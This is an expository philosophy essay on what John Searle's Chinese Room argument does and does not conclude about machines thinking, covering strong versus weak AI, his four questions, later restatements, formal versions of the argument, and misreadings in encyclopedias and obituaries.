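# What the Chinese Room Argument Does and Does Not Conclude About Machines Thinking

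## The Chinese Room and the claim it was written against

The Chinese Room is a thought experiment about computers and understanding that the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published in *Minds, brains, and programs* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 1980). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a computer program is never by itself enough to produce understanding.

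The journal printed the article alongside more than two dozen commentaries, and the dispute has continued since. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, it is probably the most discussed philosophical argument in cognitive science since the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a computer able to pass for a person in typed conversation should count as intelligent. By 1991 the computer scientist Pat Hayes had defined cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting Searle.

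Searle wrote the Chinese Room argument against a view he called "strong AI", which holds that a computer with the right program literally has a mind and that the program explains how human minds work. By the late 1970s, some artificial intelligence researchers were saying that their programs already understood English. Searle's example was the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, whose programs answered questions about stories, though he added in a note that Schank himself did not necessarily hold this view.

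Schank's group wanted a program that could answer questions about things a story leaves out. Suppose a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, readers will say no, although the story never mentions eating, because they know how restaurants work. If he is pleased with the hamburger and leaves a large tip, they will say yes. The program stored a representation of what people know about restaurants and used it to print the sort of answers people give. Searle meant his argument to apply equally to older language programs, such as Terry Winograd's SHRDLU and Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, and to any other computer simulation of human mental life.

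### The room

Searle tested a theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked the way the theory describes. So he put himself in the computer's place and imagined being locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and is not even sure he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles.

Then he gets a second batch of Chinese, with rules for matching its symbols to those in the first batch. The rules are in English, and he understands them as well as any native speaker. They identify the Chinese symbols entirely by shape, so he can apply them without knowing what any symbol means. Finally he gets a third batch, with more English instructions that explain how to relate it to the other two and which shapes to hand back in response to which shapes.

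Unknown to the man, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They refer to what he hands back as answers and to the English rules as the program. These names match the parts of Schank's system, so the man does by hand what Schank's computer did.

After a while he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody who sees only his answers can tell them from a native Chinese speaker's. Searle stipulates this. No such rule book existed in 1980, and Schank's programs could answer only a few questions about what went on in a restaurant. The stipulation favours Searle's opponents because it grants that a program can produce the right answers, and leaves only the question of whether doing so amounts to understanding.

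The people outside also pass Searle stories and questions in English, a detail that his shorter retellings leave out. He answers these as any English reader would, and from outside, his English and Chinese answers are equally good. But he answers the English questions by understanding the story, which is about a man and a hamburger, and the Chinese ones by manipulating symbols according to their shapes, without knowing what they are about.

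I think the English half of the thought experiment matters more than it first appears to. The man, the room and the quality of the answers are the same in both languages, yet he understands only English. Someone reading the answers cannot see this difference, but the man can compare the two cases directly, and he knows what understanding a story is like because he understands the English one.

In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) retells the thought experiment for a general audience. He has baskets of Chinese symbols and a single English rule book for matching one symbol with another. People outside hand in symbols that ask for his favourite colour, and he hands back symbols meaning that it is blue and that he also likes green a lot, without knowing that the exchange is about colours. This version drops the script and the story, so it no longer depends on Schank's way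 of building a program.

### Programs, symbols and meanings

Five terms carry most of the argument, and Searle uses each of them fairly strictly.

A *program* is a set of rules for changing symbols according to their shape alone. In column addition, for example, children learn to write 2 and carry 1 when a 7 is above a 5. A child can follow that rule by looking only at the shapes of the digits, without thinking about quantities. The rules in Turing's early theory of computing were even simpler, such as "print a 0, move one square along a tape and erase a 1."

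To *run* a program (Searle also writes "instantiate" and "implement") is to be a physical system whose steps follow the program's rules. A shopkeeper who adds up a bill on paper and a till that adds up the same bill can run the same program, although they have almost nothing physical in common. In Searle's 1980 room, a person runs a program for Chinese conversation, which makes the room an example of what Turing called a paper machine. In 1948 Turing described a paper machine for chess, a program in ordinary English for a person to carry out. The operator need not know how to play chess, or even that the symbols he writes down are chess moves.

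Because the rules refer only to shapes, anything that can change the shapes as the rules require can run the program. Searle cites Weizenbaum's demonstration that one can build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones, and adds water pipes and wind machines. He chose absurd examples to show that if having a mind is just running the right program, then the pipes and stones would have minds too, provided that someone arranged them to follow the rules.

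*Syntax* covers the shapes of symbols and the rules for combining and changing them. *Semantics* is what the symbols mean. A typist who copies a letter in a language she cannot read is working only with syntax, while the friend who reads the letter and learns that the wedding is off has understood its semantics. Searle's example is a computer that prints "4" when someone types in "2 plus 2 equals?". On his account, the computer has no idea that "4" means four, or that it means anything. He argues that the symbols have no interpretation at all for the computer, which is a deeper lack than missing information about how people interpret them. Anything more that a programmer supplies is more symbols.

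*Intentionality* is the property of being about something, and it has no special connection with doing things on purpose. The belief that it is raining has intentionality because it is about the weather. Desires and intentions also have it, but a general anxiety directed at nothing in particular does not. Searle uses the rain example to distinguish a belief from any string of symbols. An English speaker and a German speaker can both believe that it is raining and express that belief in sentences that look nothing alike. The belief is defined by its content and has no particular shape.

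Understanding a story is a case of intentionality, since a reader who understands the restaurant story has thoughts about a hamburger. The abstract of the 1980 article therefore states the conclusion in terms of intentionality, although the room itself concerns understanding Chinese. Thirty years later Searle restated the conclusion to cover consciousness too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the original argument does not directly support the shift to consciousness and intentionality. The objection looks fair for consciousness, because someone could hold that running a program creates understanding without any experience. It looks weaker for intentionality, which was in the argument from the start.

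### Strong AI and weak AI

Searle attacked a claim with two parts. The first is that an appropriately programmed computer literally understands and has other mental states. The second is that the program thereby explains human understanding. Applied to Schank's work, the first part means that the machine understands the restaurant story, and the second means that what the machine and its program do explains how people understand the story.

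The first part of the claim could be true and the second false, since a machine might understand stories in a way quite unlike the human one. The Chinese Room tests the first part directly, by giving a man the program and asking whether he understands. Searle claimed less against the second part. He thought the example showed that a program could not be the whole explanation of understanding, but he allowed that he had not shown that programs play no part in it, only that nobody had given a reason to believe they do.

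Strong AI goes further than the claim that some computers may turn out to have minds. As Searle explained in 1990, it holds that anything running the right program with the right inputs and outputs *must* have thoughts, because there is nothing more to thinking than that. He quoted the slogan that the mind is to the brain as the program is to the hardware.

Weak AI is the claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. They help psychologists state hypotheses precisely and test them rigorously, much as computer models help people study the weather or the economy. Weak AI does not claim that a model of a mind is itself a mind, just as a model of a storm is not a storm. Searle had no objection to weak AI, "at least as far as this article is concerned", and the Chinese Room is not an argument against it.

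Searle's labels "strong AI" and "weak AI" concern whether computers have minds, but "weak" misleads people because it sounds like a judgment of how well computers perform. Someone who accepts only weak AI can expect computers to outdo people at every task, as long as he does not infer from this that they have minds. Many later writers use "strong AI" for machines with broad human-level abilities, which, unlike Searle's claim, is about performance.

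Searle cited Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, as holding the strong claim. They wrote in 1963 that the kind of cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as that of human beings, and Searle said he liked how straightforward this was. A decade after his original article, he said that "a fair number" of AI researchers held the strong claim, though by no means all.

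### What Searle meant by understanding

When Searle presented the room to people in AI, some of them objected that understanding comes in degrees, kinds and levels, and that whether a person understands something is sometimes a matter for decision rather than a plain fact. Searle agreed but thought this beside the point, because his argument needs only clear cases of understanding and of not understanding. He understood stories in English, stories in French less well, stories in German less well again, and stories in Chinese not at all. He claimed that a programmed computer's understanding is zero, like his understanding of Chinese, rather than partial, like his understanding of German.

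Saying that someone understands how a lock works usually implies that she has thoughts about the lock and that they are correct. Searle also narrowed the word "understand" by dropping the requirement that the thoughts be correct. The man in the room would therefore count as understanding if the Chinese symbols gave him even mistaken thoughts about a hamburger, but they give him none.

People often speak of machines as understanding things. They say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, an adding machine "knows how" to add but not to divide, and a thermostat "perceives" changes in temperature. Searle took such talk to be metaphor, and nothing follows from it about what the machines are like. He suggested that people naturally attribute human mental states to tools because tools are extensions of human purposes. If the defenders of strong AI meant only that a computer understands stories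 in the way that a door understands the signal from its photoelectric cell, he thought the issue would not be worth discussing. He was addressing Newell and Simon's stronger claim that computers understand in the same sense in which he understood English.

John McCarthy, another pioneer of AI, wrote in 1979 that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and he did not mean this as a metaphor. Searle replied that beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational, and he could not see how a piece of metal on the wall could have beliefs of any of these kinds. He also thought that McCarthy's view would ruin strong AI as a science of the mind, since such a science should explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers.

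The second point has some force against anyone who wants AI to be a branch of psychology. But on the central question of whether thermostats have beliefs, Searle said that he was asserting his view without argument. He held that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, and that a theory that denies this is false. This is unlikely to persuade a reader who agrees with McCarthy.

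Searle's argument depends only on the premise that the man does not understand Chinese in the sense in which he understands English, and not on the thermostat example. Many of his critics grant this premise but attribute the understanding to something else, such as the whole system of man, rule book and paper. A smaller number reject the premise and hold that the man might understand Chinese without realising it.

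Readers have drawn very different conclusions about what follows for machines if the man in the room understands no Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the argument in one place as an attempt to show conclusively that digital computers can never understand language or think, and notes in another that it does not purport to show that no machine can think. The two descriptions do not strictly contradict each other, since a digital computer is only one sort of machine, but the first is a good deal broader than Searle's own account. He said in 1990 that he had not tried to prove that "a computer cannot think".

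## Searle's answers to four questions about thinking machines

Near the end of the 1980 article, Searle asked four questions about whether machines can think. He answered yes to the first three and no to the last, which he said people usually confuse with one or more of the others. His answers depend on small differences in the wording of the questions.

### Machines, artifacts and digital computers

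Searle's answer to "Could a machine think?" was that obviously one could, because human beings are machines and they think. He left "machine" undefined in 1980, but in his 1990 article he took it to mean a physical system capable of performing certain functions, and asked what else anyone could mean by it. That definition covers hearts, clocks and people. A reader could reject his answer by using "machine" more narrowly, or by holding that a non-physical soul does a person's thinking.

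Searle thought that a machine could think, and that only a machine could, because he took thinking to be something that physical processes bring about. Part of his complaint against strong AI was that it is a theory about programs, which are not machines, and so explains little about thinking.

Searle again answered yes to the question "Could an artifact, a man-made machine think?", provided that people could make a machine with a nervous system, neurons and all the rest, sufficiently like ours. "If you can exactly duplicate the causes, you could duplicate the effects," he wrote. He did not claim that anyone knows how to do this, only that being manufactured does not stop a thing from thinking. He thought some other chemistry might also work, and treated this as a question for experiment.

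Some people at Berkeley told Searle that engineers would eventually build devices with whatever causal processes thinking needs, and that these devices would be artificial intelligence. Searle called this the many mansions reply and said he had no real objection to it. His only complaint was that it gives up strong AI's original claim that mental processes *are* computations on symbols, and so leaves him nothing to argue against.

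To the question "Could a digital computer think?", Searle answered "of course, yes", provided that "digital computer" means anything that can correctly be described, at some level, as running a computer program. People fit that description, since they run any number of programs, and people think. But almost everything else fits it too. Searle said that his stomach runs any number of programs at some level of description, and he wrote at the end of the article that everything is a digital computer. His yes is therefore correct but nearly empty, because we can't tell whether a thing thinks from the fact that it is a digital computer in this sense.

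### Thinking solely because of a program

Searle's last question was whether something could think "solely in virtue of being a computer with the right sort of program". He called this the right question to ask, and his answer was no.

The answer changes because this question is about everything that runs the program. One example is enough to show that a machine or a digital computer could think, and human beings are one. But running the right program is enough for thinking only if anything that runs it thinks, so a single counterexample makes the answer no. Searle's counterexample is the man in the room. He already has a mind, so if the program could produce understanding of Chinese, he ought to end up with some. Searle concluded that the program adds nothing to what the man understood before he began.

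His reason was that running a program involves syntax but no semantics. He even hesitated to call the process symbol manipulation, because the symbols don't stand for anything. In his view, any meaning a computer appears to handle comes from the people who program it and the people who read its output.

Searle can consistently say that a digital computer could think and that running a program is not enough for thinking, because a brain can run a program and think without the program being what makes it think. He argues in the abstract of his 1980 article that if brains produce minds, and no program is enough to produce one, then brains cannot produce minds by running a program.

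### A brain, its copy, an adding machine and a laptop

To show how the questions differ, the table applies Searle's answers to a human brain, an artificial neuron-for-neuron copy of one, an adding machine, and a laptop running a chat program. It uses "digital computer" in Searle's broad 1980 sense.

| | Machine | Artifact | Digital computer | Does it think, on Searle's view? | Does it think solely because of a program? |
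|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Artificial copy of a brain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it duplicates the relevant causes | No |
| Adding machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Laptop running a chat program | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but the Chinese Room alone does not show this | No |

The example of the brain is enough to answer whether a machine or a digital computer could think. It doesn't answer whether an artifact could, because nobody manufactured the brain, so Searle imagined a manufactured copy of it.

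By "copy," Searle meant a physical reconstruction that works as the brain works. A program that reproduces the sequence of neuron firings would not count, because he thought it copies only the pattern of firings, not the brain's ability to produce mental states. Both the reconstruction and the simulation run the brain's programs, in the broad sense, so any difference between them must lie in what the physical parts do.

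An adding machine is a machine, an artifact and a digital computer, but Searle held that it understands nothing. So his yes answers mean that some machines could think, and do not imply that any particular machine does. He did not derive his view of adding machines from the Chinese Room, but asserted it without argument, as he did for thermostats.

The laptop is the hardest of the four cases. In 1980 Searle concluded that Schank's computer understood nothing because it had "nothing more than I have" when he followed the rules for Chinese. That is true of the program, but the computer also has circuits and currents that the man lacks. Even if the program is not enough for understanding, concluding that the laptop understands nothing requires the further premise that its circuits do not produce understanding by themselves.

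Searle believed that computers are not conscious, but he did not claim that the Chinese Room proves it. He wrote in 1990 that his computers give off heat, a hum and sometimes crunching sounds, and that there is no logically compelling reason why they could not give off consciousness too. He thought this scientifically "out of the question", but said his argument was not meant to refute it. The possibility would do little to support strong AI, because the consciousness would be due to the hardware, and defenders of strong AI hold that the hardware does not matter.

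### The list in *Scientific American*

Searle's 1990 article appeared in *Scientific American* beside "Could a Machine Think?", a reply by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. Searle opened with the same question and answered yes. He added that, for all anyone knows, people might make a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. He said this might turn out to be impossible, but "we certainly do not know that yet".

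He then turned to what he called a completely different question, whether a machine could think *just by virtue of* running a program. The answer to this question depends on the abstract properties of programs, which can run on any material able to carry them, whereas whether a machine can think at all depends on the physical and causal properties of actual or possible systems. Here he merges the two 1980 questions about machines and artifacts into one, and moves the question about digital computers to a list after the argument.

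Searle made four points. First, he had not tried to prove that a computer cannot think, because anything that a computer can simulate, including a brain, counts as a computer under some description, and brains think. Second, he had not tried to show that only biological systems can think. Brains are the only systems that we know to think, but others may exist elsewhere in the universe, and people may come to make some. He regarded this question as "up for grabs". In his remaining points, he explained that he had been trying to refute strong AI, the claim that anything with the right program *must* think.

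Searle spelled this out because he believed that the Churchlands had mistaken strong AI for the claim that computers *might* turn out to think, and that they thought he was denying it on grounds of common sense. If strong AI were that claim, his argument would be a poor one, because a program's failure to guarantee thought in one case does not show that no computer ever thinks.

Still, Searle is partly to blame for the way people remember him. He ends the same article with an American football image, writing that the computer does not get to the 40-yard line and then stop short of the goal, because it "doesn't even get started". He meant that a program does not think merely by simulating thinking. But a reader who remembers only the football image will think he ruled out thinking computers altogether.

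### Who decides whether something is a computer

In 1980 Searle assumed that whether a thing runs a program is a plain fact about it. He dropped the assumption in March 1990, two months after the *Scientific American* article appeared. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, he argued that nothing is a computer simply because of its physics.

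Searle started from Turing's definition of computing in terms of 0s and 1s. Inside a computer there are only voltages, and engineers have decided to let one voltage count as 0 and another as 1. Many other physical differences would work. The philosopher Ned Block had described a version that uses cats, mice and cheese.

Searle contrasted computation with carburettors. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel, but nobody proposes making one out of pigeons, because it has to produce a certain physical effect. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn did suggest that trained pigeons could carry out a computation, because the only requirement is that someone can treat their pecks as the right symbols.

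Searle drew two consequences from this. The first is that everything is a digital computer under some description. He claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same structure as the program. The second, which he thought mattered more, is that physical facts never determine whether a thing is computing. A rock might be shaped like a chair, but it functions as a chair only if somebody uses it as one. Similarly, he thought, a scientist could find a pattern in the brain that matches a program, but it would be a computation only relative to someone who interpreted it as one.

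Searle said this argument was different from the Chinese Room and that he should have seen it ten years earlier. The Chinese Room was meant to show that meaning is not intrinsic to symbols, whereas the new argument was that symbols are not intrinsic to physical things.

This changes what his answer about digital computers means. In 1980 Searle said that a digital computer could think, because people are digital computers and they think. After the address, that yes means only that someone could describe some thinking things as running a program. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, he said that brains are digital computers in a trivial sense, because almost anything is, so his original yes still holds in that sense. He thought that nobody had yet given a clear sense to the question of whether brains are *intrinsically* digital computers.

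Searle also continued to deny that anything could think solely because it runs a program. According to a review of one of his later books in The New York Review of Books, his reason is that computers run programs only because people build them so that other people can interpret what they do that way. Explaining the mind as a program in the brain would therefore require another mind to interpret the brain's activity that way.

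This causes no difficulty for a laptop or an adding machine, because each has a user. The brain has no user, unless one imagines a little person inside it. Searle made an exception for someone who consciously follows rules, as Turing's human computers did, because that person is running a program whatever anyone else thinks. The man in the Chinese Room also consciously follows rules, so the thought experiment does not depend on the assumption that Searle gave up.

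The wall example is the weakest part of the address. A computer running WordStar responds to whichever key the user presses, and the wall does not. Searle granted that a stricter definition of computation, one that requires the right causal relations among a program's states and a mechanism that people can program and control, would probably exclude the wall. But he thought computation would still depend on an interpreter. A critic who disagrees can say that a laptop is in fact a computer and a wall is not. This critic cannot answer yes as easily as Searle did in 1980, though, because finding out whether the brain meets the stricter definition would take research.

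### "Computers cannot think"

Whether the Chinese Room is an argument that computers cannot think, as people often say, depends on what "computer" means. If a computer is anything that someone can describe as running a program, then on Searle's own account some computers do think, because brains are computers in that sense. If "computer" means the electronic machines that people buy, Searle believed that the ones he knew could not think, but he based this on his view of their hardware as well as on the Chinese Room.

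The summary is correct if "computer" means a thing considered only as something that runs programs. It then means that nothing thinks merely by being a computer, which is Searle's conclusion. In a 1999 restatement quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he marked this sense with the Latin word *qua* ("in the capacity of"), writing that no computer, "qua computer", has anything that the man in the room lacks.

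Reference works have often left out the qualification at first and supplied it later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* (2004) opens by calling the argument "an argument against the possibility of true artificial intelligence". That is much too broad, since Searle allowed that people might make a thinking artifact. The entry's third section correctly adds that the argument does not purport to show that machines cannot think.

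The current entry no longer opens with that sentence, but elsewhere it has moved further from Searle. In the 2004 overview, the argument's aim was to show that digital computers cannot understand language or think, and the current overview adds "now or in the future". The new introduction also includes "minds must result from biological processes" as part of the broader conclusion. Searle wrote in 1990 that he had not tried to show this. The disclaimer about machines remains, but it is in the third section, which a reader who wants only the gist may never reach.

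The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* first presents the thought experiment as a counter to claims that computers do, can or someday might think. Larry Hauser, the philosopher and Searle critic who wrote the entry, argues at the end that the experiment does not refute those claims. He writes that even if thinking is not just computation, computers might still think, including present-day ones.

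Hauser blames Searle for the confusion, accusing him of using "strong AI" sometimes for the claim that computers really think and sometimes for the claim that thinking is essentially computation. People then reason that computers either really think or only simulate thinking, that Searle has refuted strong AI, and that computers therefore only simulate thinking. The charge has some support in the 1980 abstract, where Searle describes "strong AI" as any attempt literally to create intentionality artificially, which is broader than the claim he attacks in the rest of the article. Searle settles the meaning in his 1990 list, but by then the argument had been circulating for ten years.

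The faulty inference also relies on a different definition of "weak AI" from Searle's. Hauser describes weak AI as the view that computers just simulate thought. Searle defines it as the claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, which leaves open whether any computer also has a mind. Refuting strong AI therefore does not commit anyone to the view that computers merely simulate thought.

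MIT's *John R. Searle, "Is the brain's mind a computer program?"* (2015), a set of excerpts for an introductory philosophy course, reprints all four points of Searle's 1990 list but omits the passage in which he answers that machines can think. The excerpts go straight from "Can a machine think?" to the question about programs.

Searle died on 17 September 2025 (Kuhn, 2025, *John Searle (1932-2025)*), and some notices of his death repeated the misreading. Semafor's *'Chinese room' philosopher John Searle dies* (2025) says he argued that AI "could never be conscious", but he had written that a conscious machine made of silicon chips might be possible, for all anyone knew. Two sentences later, the notice comes much closer to his view when it says that computers executing programs apply rules to symbols without understanding.

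The summary line of the Guardian's obituary, which David (2025) reposted on a Newcastle University blog in *John Searle obituary*, has a milder version, in which the thought experiment "rebuts the idea that computers can think as humans do". This would be fair if it meant that computers do not think merely by running programs, but few readers will take it that way. *John Searle (1932-2025)* (2025), from Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, avoids the problem by mentioning his "Chinese Room Argument on artificial intelligence" without stating a conclusion.

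## What "not sufficient" rules out and what it leaves open

Searle holds that running a program is not sufficient for understanding, but people often credit him with the claim that nothing running a program understands. Similarly, striking a match is not sufficient for a flame, because the match may be wet. A wet match doesn't show that struck matches never light, and it isn't evidence about other ways to start a fire. The formal versions of Searle's argument make the difference between the two claims about programs easier to see.

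### The argument in two forms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the argument as a short reductio ad absurdum, a refutation that shows a claim leads to something false. In this version, C is a program for conversing fluently in Chinese, and a computing system is anything, human or not, that can run a program.

1. If strong AI is true, some program C gives an understanding of Chinese to any computing system that runs it.
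2. Searle could run C without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Strong AI holds that *any* system that runs C *must* understand, so a single possible exception refutes it, even though Searle never ran such a program.

"Thereby" matters because a person might run C and understand Chinese for some other reason. This is why Searle needed a language he didn't know. If he had followed Schank's rules by hand in English, the language of Schank's stories, he would have understood the stories by reading them, and nobody could have told whether the program had contributed anything.

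If the thought experiment covered only one rule book, a defender of strong AI could reply that it was the wrong one. Searle therefore stipulates that he can have "any formal program you like". Whatever program his opponent names, he imagines running it and still understanding no Chinese.

Searle gave the longer form in his 1984 book *Minds, Brains and Science*, and again in *Scientific American* with slightly different wording. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the 1990 version, in which three "axioms" lead to a conclusion:

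1. Programs are formal (syntactic).
2. Minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics.
4. Therefore programs are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds.

If programs were *constitutive* of minds, having a mind would consist in running a program, in the way that being a bachelor consists in being an unmarried man. If they were *sufficient* for minds, running the right one would always bring a mind with it, whatever having a mind consists in. Searle denies both. (He adds a further axiom, about brains, to reach his conclusions about artifacts.)

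To see why the conclusion follows, suppose running the right program were enough for a mind. Every mind has contents, so running that program would also be enough for contents. But a program consists only of syntax, so syntax would be enough for semantics, which contradicts the third axiom.

Searle uses the thought experiment to support the third axiom, because the man has all the syntax and none of the semantics. Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, points out that the story, taken strictly, shows only that the man lacks the mental states of a Chinese speaker. To reach a general principle about syntax, Searle also needs the premise that if the man lacks those states, then syntax is not sufficient for mental content. Shaffer rejects this premise and therefore the argument's soundness. But even a reader who accepts the premise can conclude only that syntax is not sufficient.

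### Three claims about one program

Let P be the program that the man in the room follows. Write R*x* for "*x* runs P" and U*x* for "*x* understands Chinese", and let *x* be any possible thing, since the argument allows imaginary cases. If P is the right sort of program, strong AI implies ∀*x*(R*x* → U*x*), which means that everything that runs P understands Chinese. Several claims sound like the opposite of this:

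- "No guarantee": running P does not guarantee understanding. In symbols, ∃*x*(R*x* ∧ ¬U*x*), or something could run P and not understand Chinese.
- "Never": nothing that runs P understands. In symbols, ∀*x*(R*x* → ¬U*x*), or whatever runs P fails to understand Chinese.
- "Not needed": understanding does not require P. In symbols, ∃*x*(U*x* ∧ ¬R*x*), or something could understand Chinese without running P.

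Strong AI implies that running P guarantees understanding Chinese. In the story, the man runs P and does not understand Chinese, so running P does not guarantee understanding. The story does not show that nothing running P could understand Chinese, just as one wet match that fails to light does not show that no struck match lights. Nor does it show that running P is unnecessary for understanding Chinese, because that would take an example of someone who understands Chinese without running P.

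Searle claimed only that nobody had given a reason to think understanding requires running a program, not that he had shown it does not. This puts the burden of proof on his opponents but leaves the question open. Chinese speakers almost certainly do not run Schank's restaurant program, but we know that from comparing the program with what people can do, not from the Chinese room argument. If P is instead the ideal program that strong AI's defenders hope to find, they can maintain that every Chinese speaker runs it.

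Understanding does require a program in a trivial sense. If everything is a digital computer, as Searle said in 1980, then everyone who understands Chinese runs some program, just as everyone who understands Chinese has a weight. We can't infer anything from either fact about how people understand Chinese.

### Chinese speakers who happen to run the program

Searle describes a case in which a program does not guarantee understanding, even though some of those who run it do understand. He supposes that "by some miracle" Chinese speakers realise Schank's program exactly. The same program could still run in English speakers, water pipes or computers, and he says that none of these understands Chinese.

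The table compares this case with the man in the room and a laptop. It also includes a Chinese speaker who does not run the program, because showing that the program is not needed for understanding Chinese would require such an example.

| | Runs P? | Understands Chinese? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese speaker who happens to realise P | Yes | Yes | "Never" is false |
| Man in the room | Yes | No | "No guarantee" is true |
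| Laptop running P | Yes | The room does not settle this | Nothing yet |
| Chinese speaker who does not run P | No | Yes | "Not needed" would be true, but the story contains no such person |

If the Chinese Room proved "never", it would rule out the first row of the table, and Searle's own example would be impossible.

Searle argues that the program is not what gives Chinese speakers their understanding. An English speaker can run the same program without understanding Chinese, so the Chinese speakers must have something else that makes the difference. That reasoning is good, but it does not show that the program contributes nothing. If someone strikes a dry match and a wet one in the same way, the dryness explains why only one of them lights, but the dry match still had to be struck. Searle himself wrote only that his example had suggested, "though certainly not demonstrated", that the program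 is irrelevant to his understanding of English stories.

Searle was less careful about the laptop, or at least about the computers of his day, which he listed with the English speakers and water pipes as things that do not understand. The thought experiment gives him no direct evidence for this. He imagines running the program himself and asks whether he would understand, but nobody can do this on a laptop's behalf. Running P is compatible with both understanding and not understanding, as the Chinese speaker and the man show. So learning that a laptop runs P does not tell us whether it understands, and Searle needs another premise to conclude that it doesn't.

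### From "not sufficient" to "zero"

In his 1980 article, Searle uses the premise that the computer has "nothing more than I have" to move from a man who doesn't understand Chinese to the much broader conclusion that a programmed computer understands nothing. He applies this conclusion to stories in any language, including the English ones that Schank's computer actually handled.

Whether the premise is true depends on what we count as something a computer has. If we consider the laptop only as running P, it must be like the man in this respect, because both apply the same rules to the same symbols. But then it follows only that the program gives the laptop no understanding, just as it gave the man none.

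A laptop running a program is also a physical machine, with circuits and currents. Searle may well be right that these produce no understanding, but his thought experiment cannot show it, because the man in the room follows a program and has no such circuits.

The man has a brain, which is the right kind of thing to understand with, but his failure to understand Chinese by following P doesn't show that a laptop running P would fail too. When he follows P, his brain contributes the ability to read English instructions and compare shapes. His failure shows that this activity does not amount to understanding Chinese, but it leaves open whether quite different physical processes in another machine do.

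Searle's 1999 restatement, with its "*qua* computer", avoids the difficulty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, he concludes from the man's case only that no other digital computer understands Chinese "solely on that basis". This conclusion follows because Searle limits both it and the premise to what a computer has by running programs. In 1980 he limited neither. But the 1999 version does not show that a computer's understanding is "zero", since a computer might understand on some other basis.

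Stevan Harnad, who was editor of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* when it published Searle's article, reaches a similar conclusion about computers by a different argument. In *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, Harnad (2001) describes Searle's target as *computationalism*, the theory that mental states are nothing more than states of running the right program. Computationalists also hold that these states don't depend on hardware, so if one thing running the program has a certain mental state, everything running it does. When Searle takes the computer's place, he runs the program and doesn't understand Chinese. By the computationalists' own principle, the computer doesn't understand Chinese either, so computationalism is false.

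The step from the man to the computer is valid here only if we assume that hardware makes no difference. That assumption is part of the theory Harnad is refuting, so anyone who accepts the refutation has to give up the theory and, with it, the reason for thinking that the computer must be like the man. The refutation does not need the computer, because if computationalism implies that everything running the program understands Chinese, the man is already a counterexample. Harnad's (2005) summary in *Searle's Chinese Room Argument*, "hence neither does the computer", leaves out the assumption about hardware.

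Harnad does recognize this limit in another context. Ordinarily, nobody can check from the inside whether something else has a mind. Searle found an exception, which Harnad calls "Searle's Periscope": if a mental state depends only on running a program, a person can run the program and find out what that state is like. Harnad says the argument would fail against a system in which some other physical process also matters, because Searle could not be the whole system. He has in mind robots and machines that mix computing with other processes. But the same must hold for a laptop if its circuits matter to whether it understands, and we would need to know whether they do.

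Replying to the biologist John Maynard Smith in The New York Review of Books, Searle said that running a program is not enough "to guarantee the presence of mental contents, conscious or otherwise". He denied having shown the stronger claim that "a computer can't be conscious".

### Simon, Hauser and Harnad on the scope of the argument

Herbert Simon came to accept part of Searle's case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "A Chinese Room that Understands" (2002), which Simon wrote with Eisenstadt, divides strong AI into two theses. "Logical strong AI" is the thesis that a program that passes the Turing test will *necessarily* understand, and Simon and Eisenstadt agree that Searle refutes it. "Empirical strong AI" is the thesis that it is *possible* to program a computer so that it convincingly meets the ordinary criteria for understanding, and they hold that the Chinese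 Room does not refute it.

These definitions differ from Searle's. Logical strong AI treats passing a conversational test as sufficient, while Searle's strong AI also requires the right program. The man in the room is a counterexample to both, since he has the program and would pass the test without understanding Chinese. Empirical strong AI is more interesting because it is a claim about what some computer could do, which one failure to understand does not refute.

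Simon and Eisenstadt also think that empirical strong AI is true and that the evidence for it is overwhelming. They argue that settling the matter requires a definition of "understand" that provides a test. Drawing on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, they say that understanding a word means using an "intension", roughly whatever determines which things the word applies to. They examine three actual programs and conclude that the programs use intensions, acquired by linking words to things detected through sensory stimuli. They add that it is easier to establish that a machine understands than that a human being does, because people can inspect how a program works.

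Much depends on how "understanding" is defined. Searle asked whether a computer understands in the way he understands English, and he would say that a program could pass Simon and Eisenstadt's test without understanding in that way. Someone who agrees with him about that can still accept their distinction between "necessarily" and "possibly", which does not depend on any of the three programs.

In *Searle's Chinese Box* (1997), Larry Hauser distinguishes "AI proper", the claims that computers can think or do think, from the theory that thinking *is* computation. He calls the Chinese Room an *ignoratio elenchi* as an argument against AI proper, meaning that it establishes something other than the point at issue. As an argument against the theory that thinking is computation, he judges it "still unsound, though more interestingly so."

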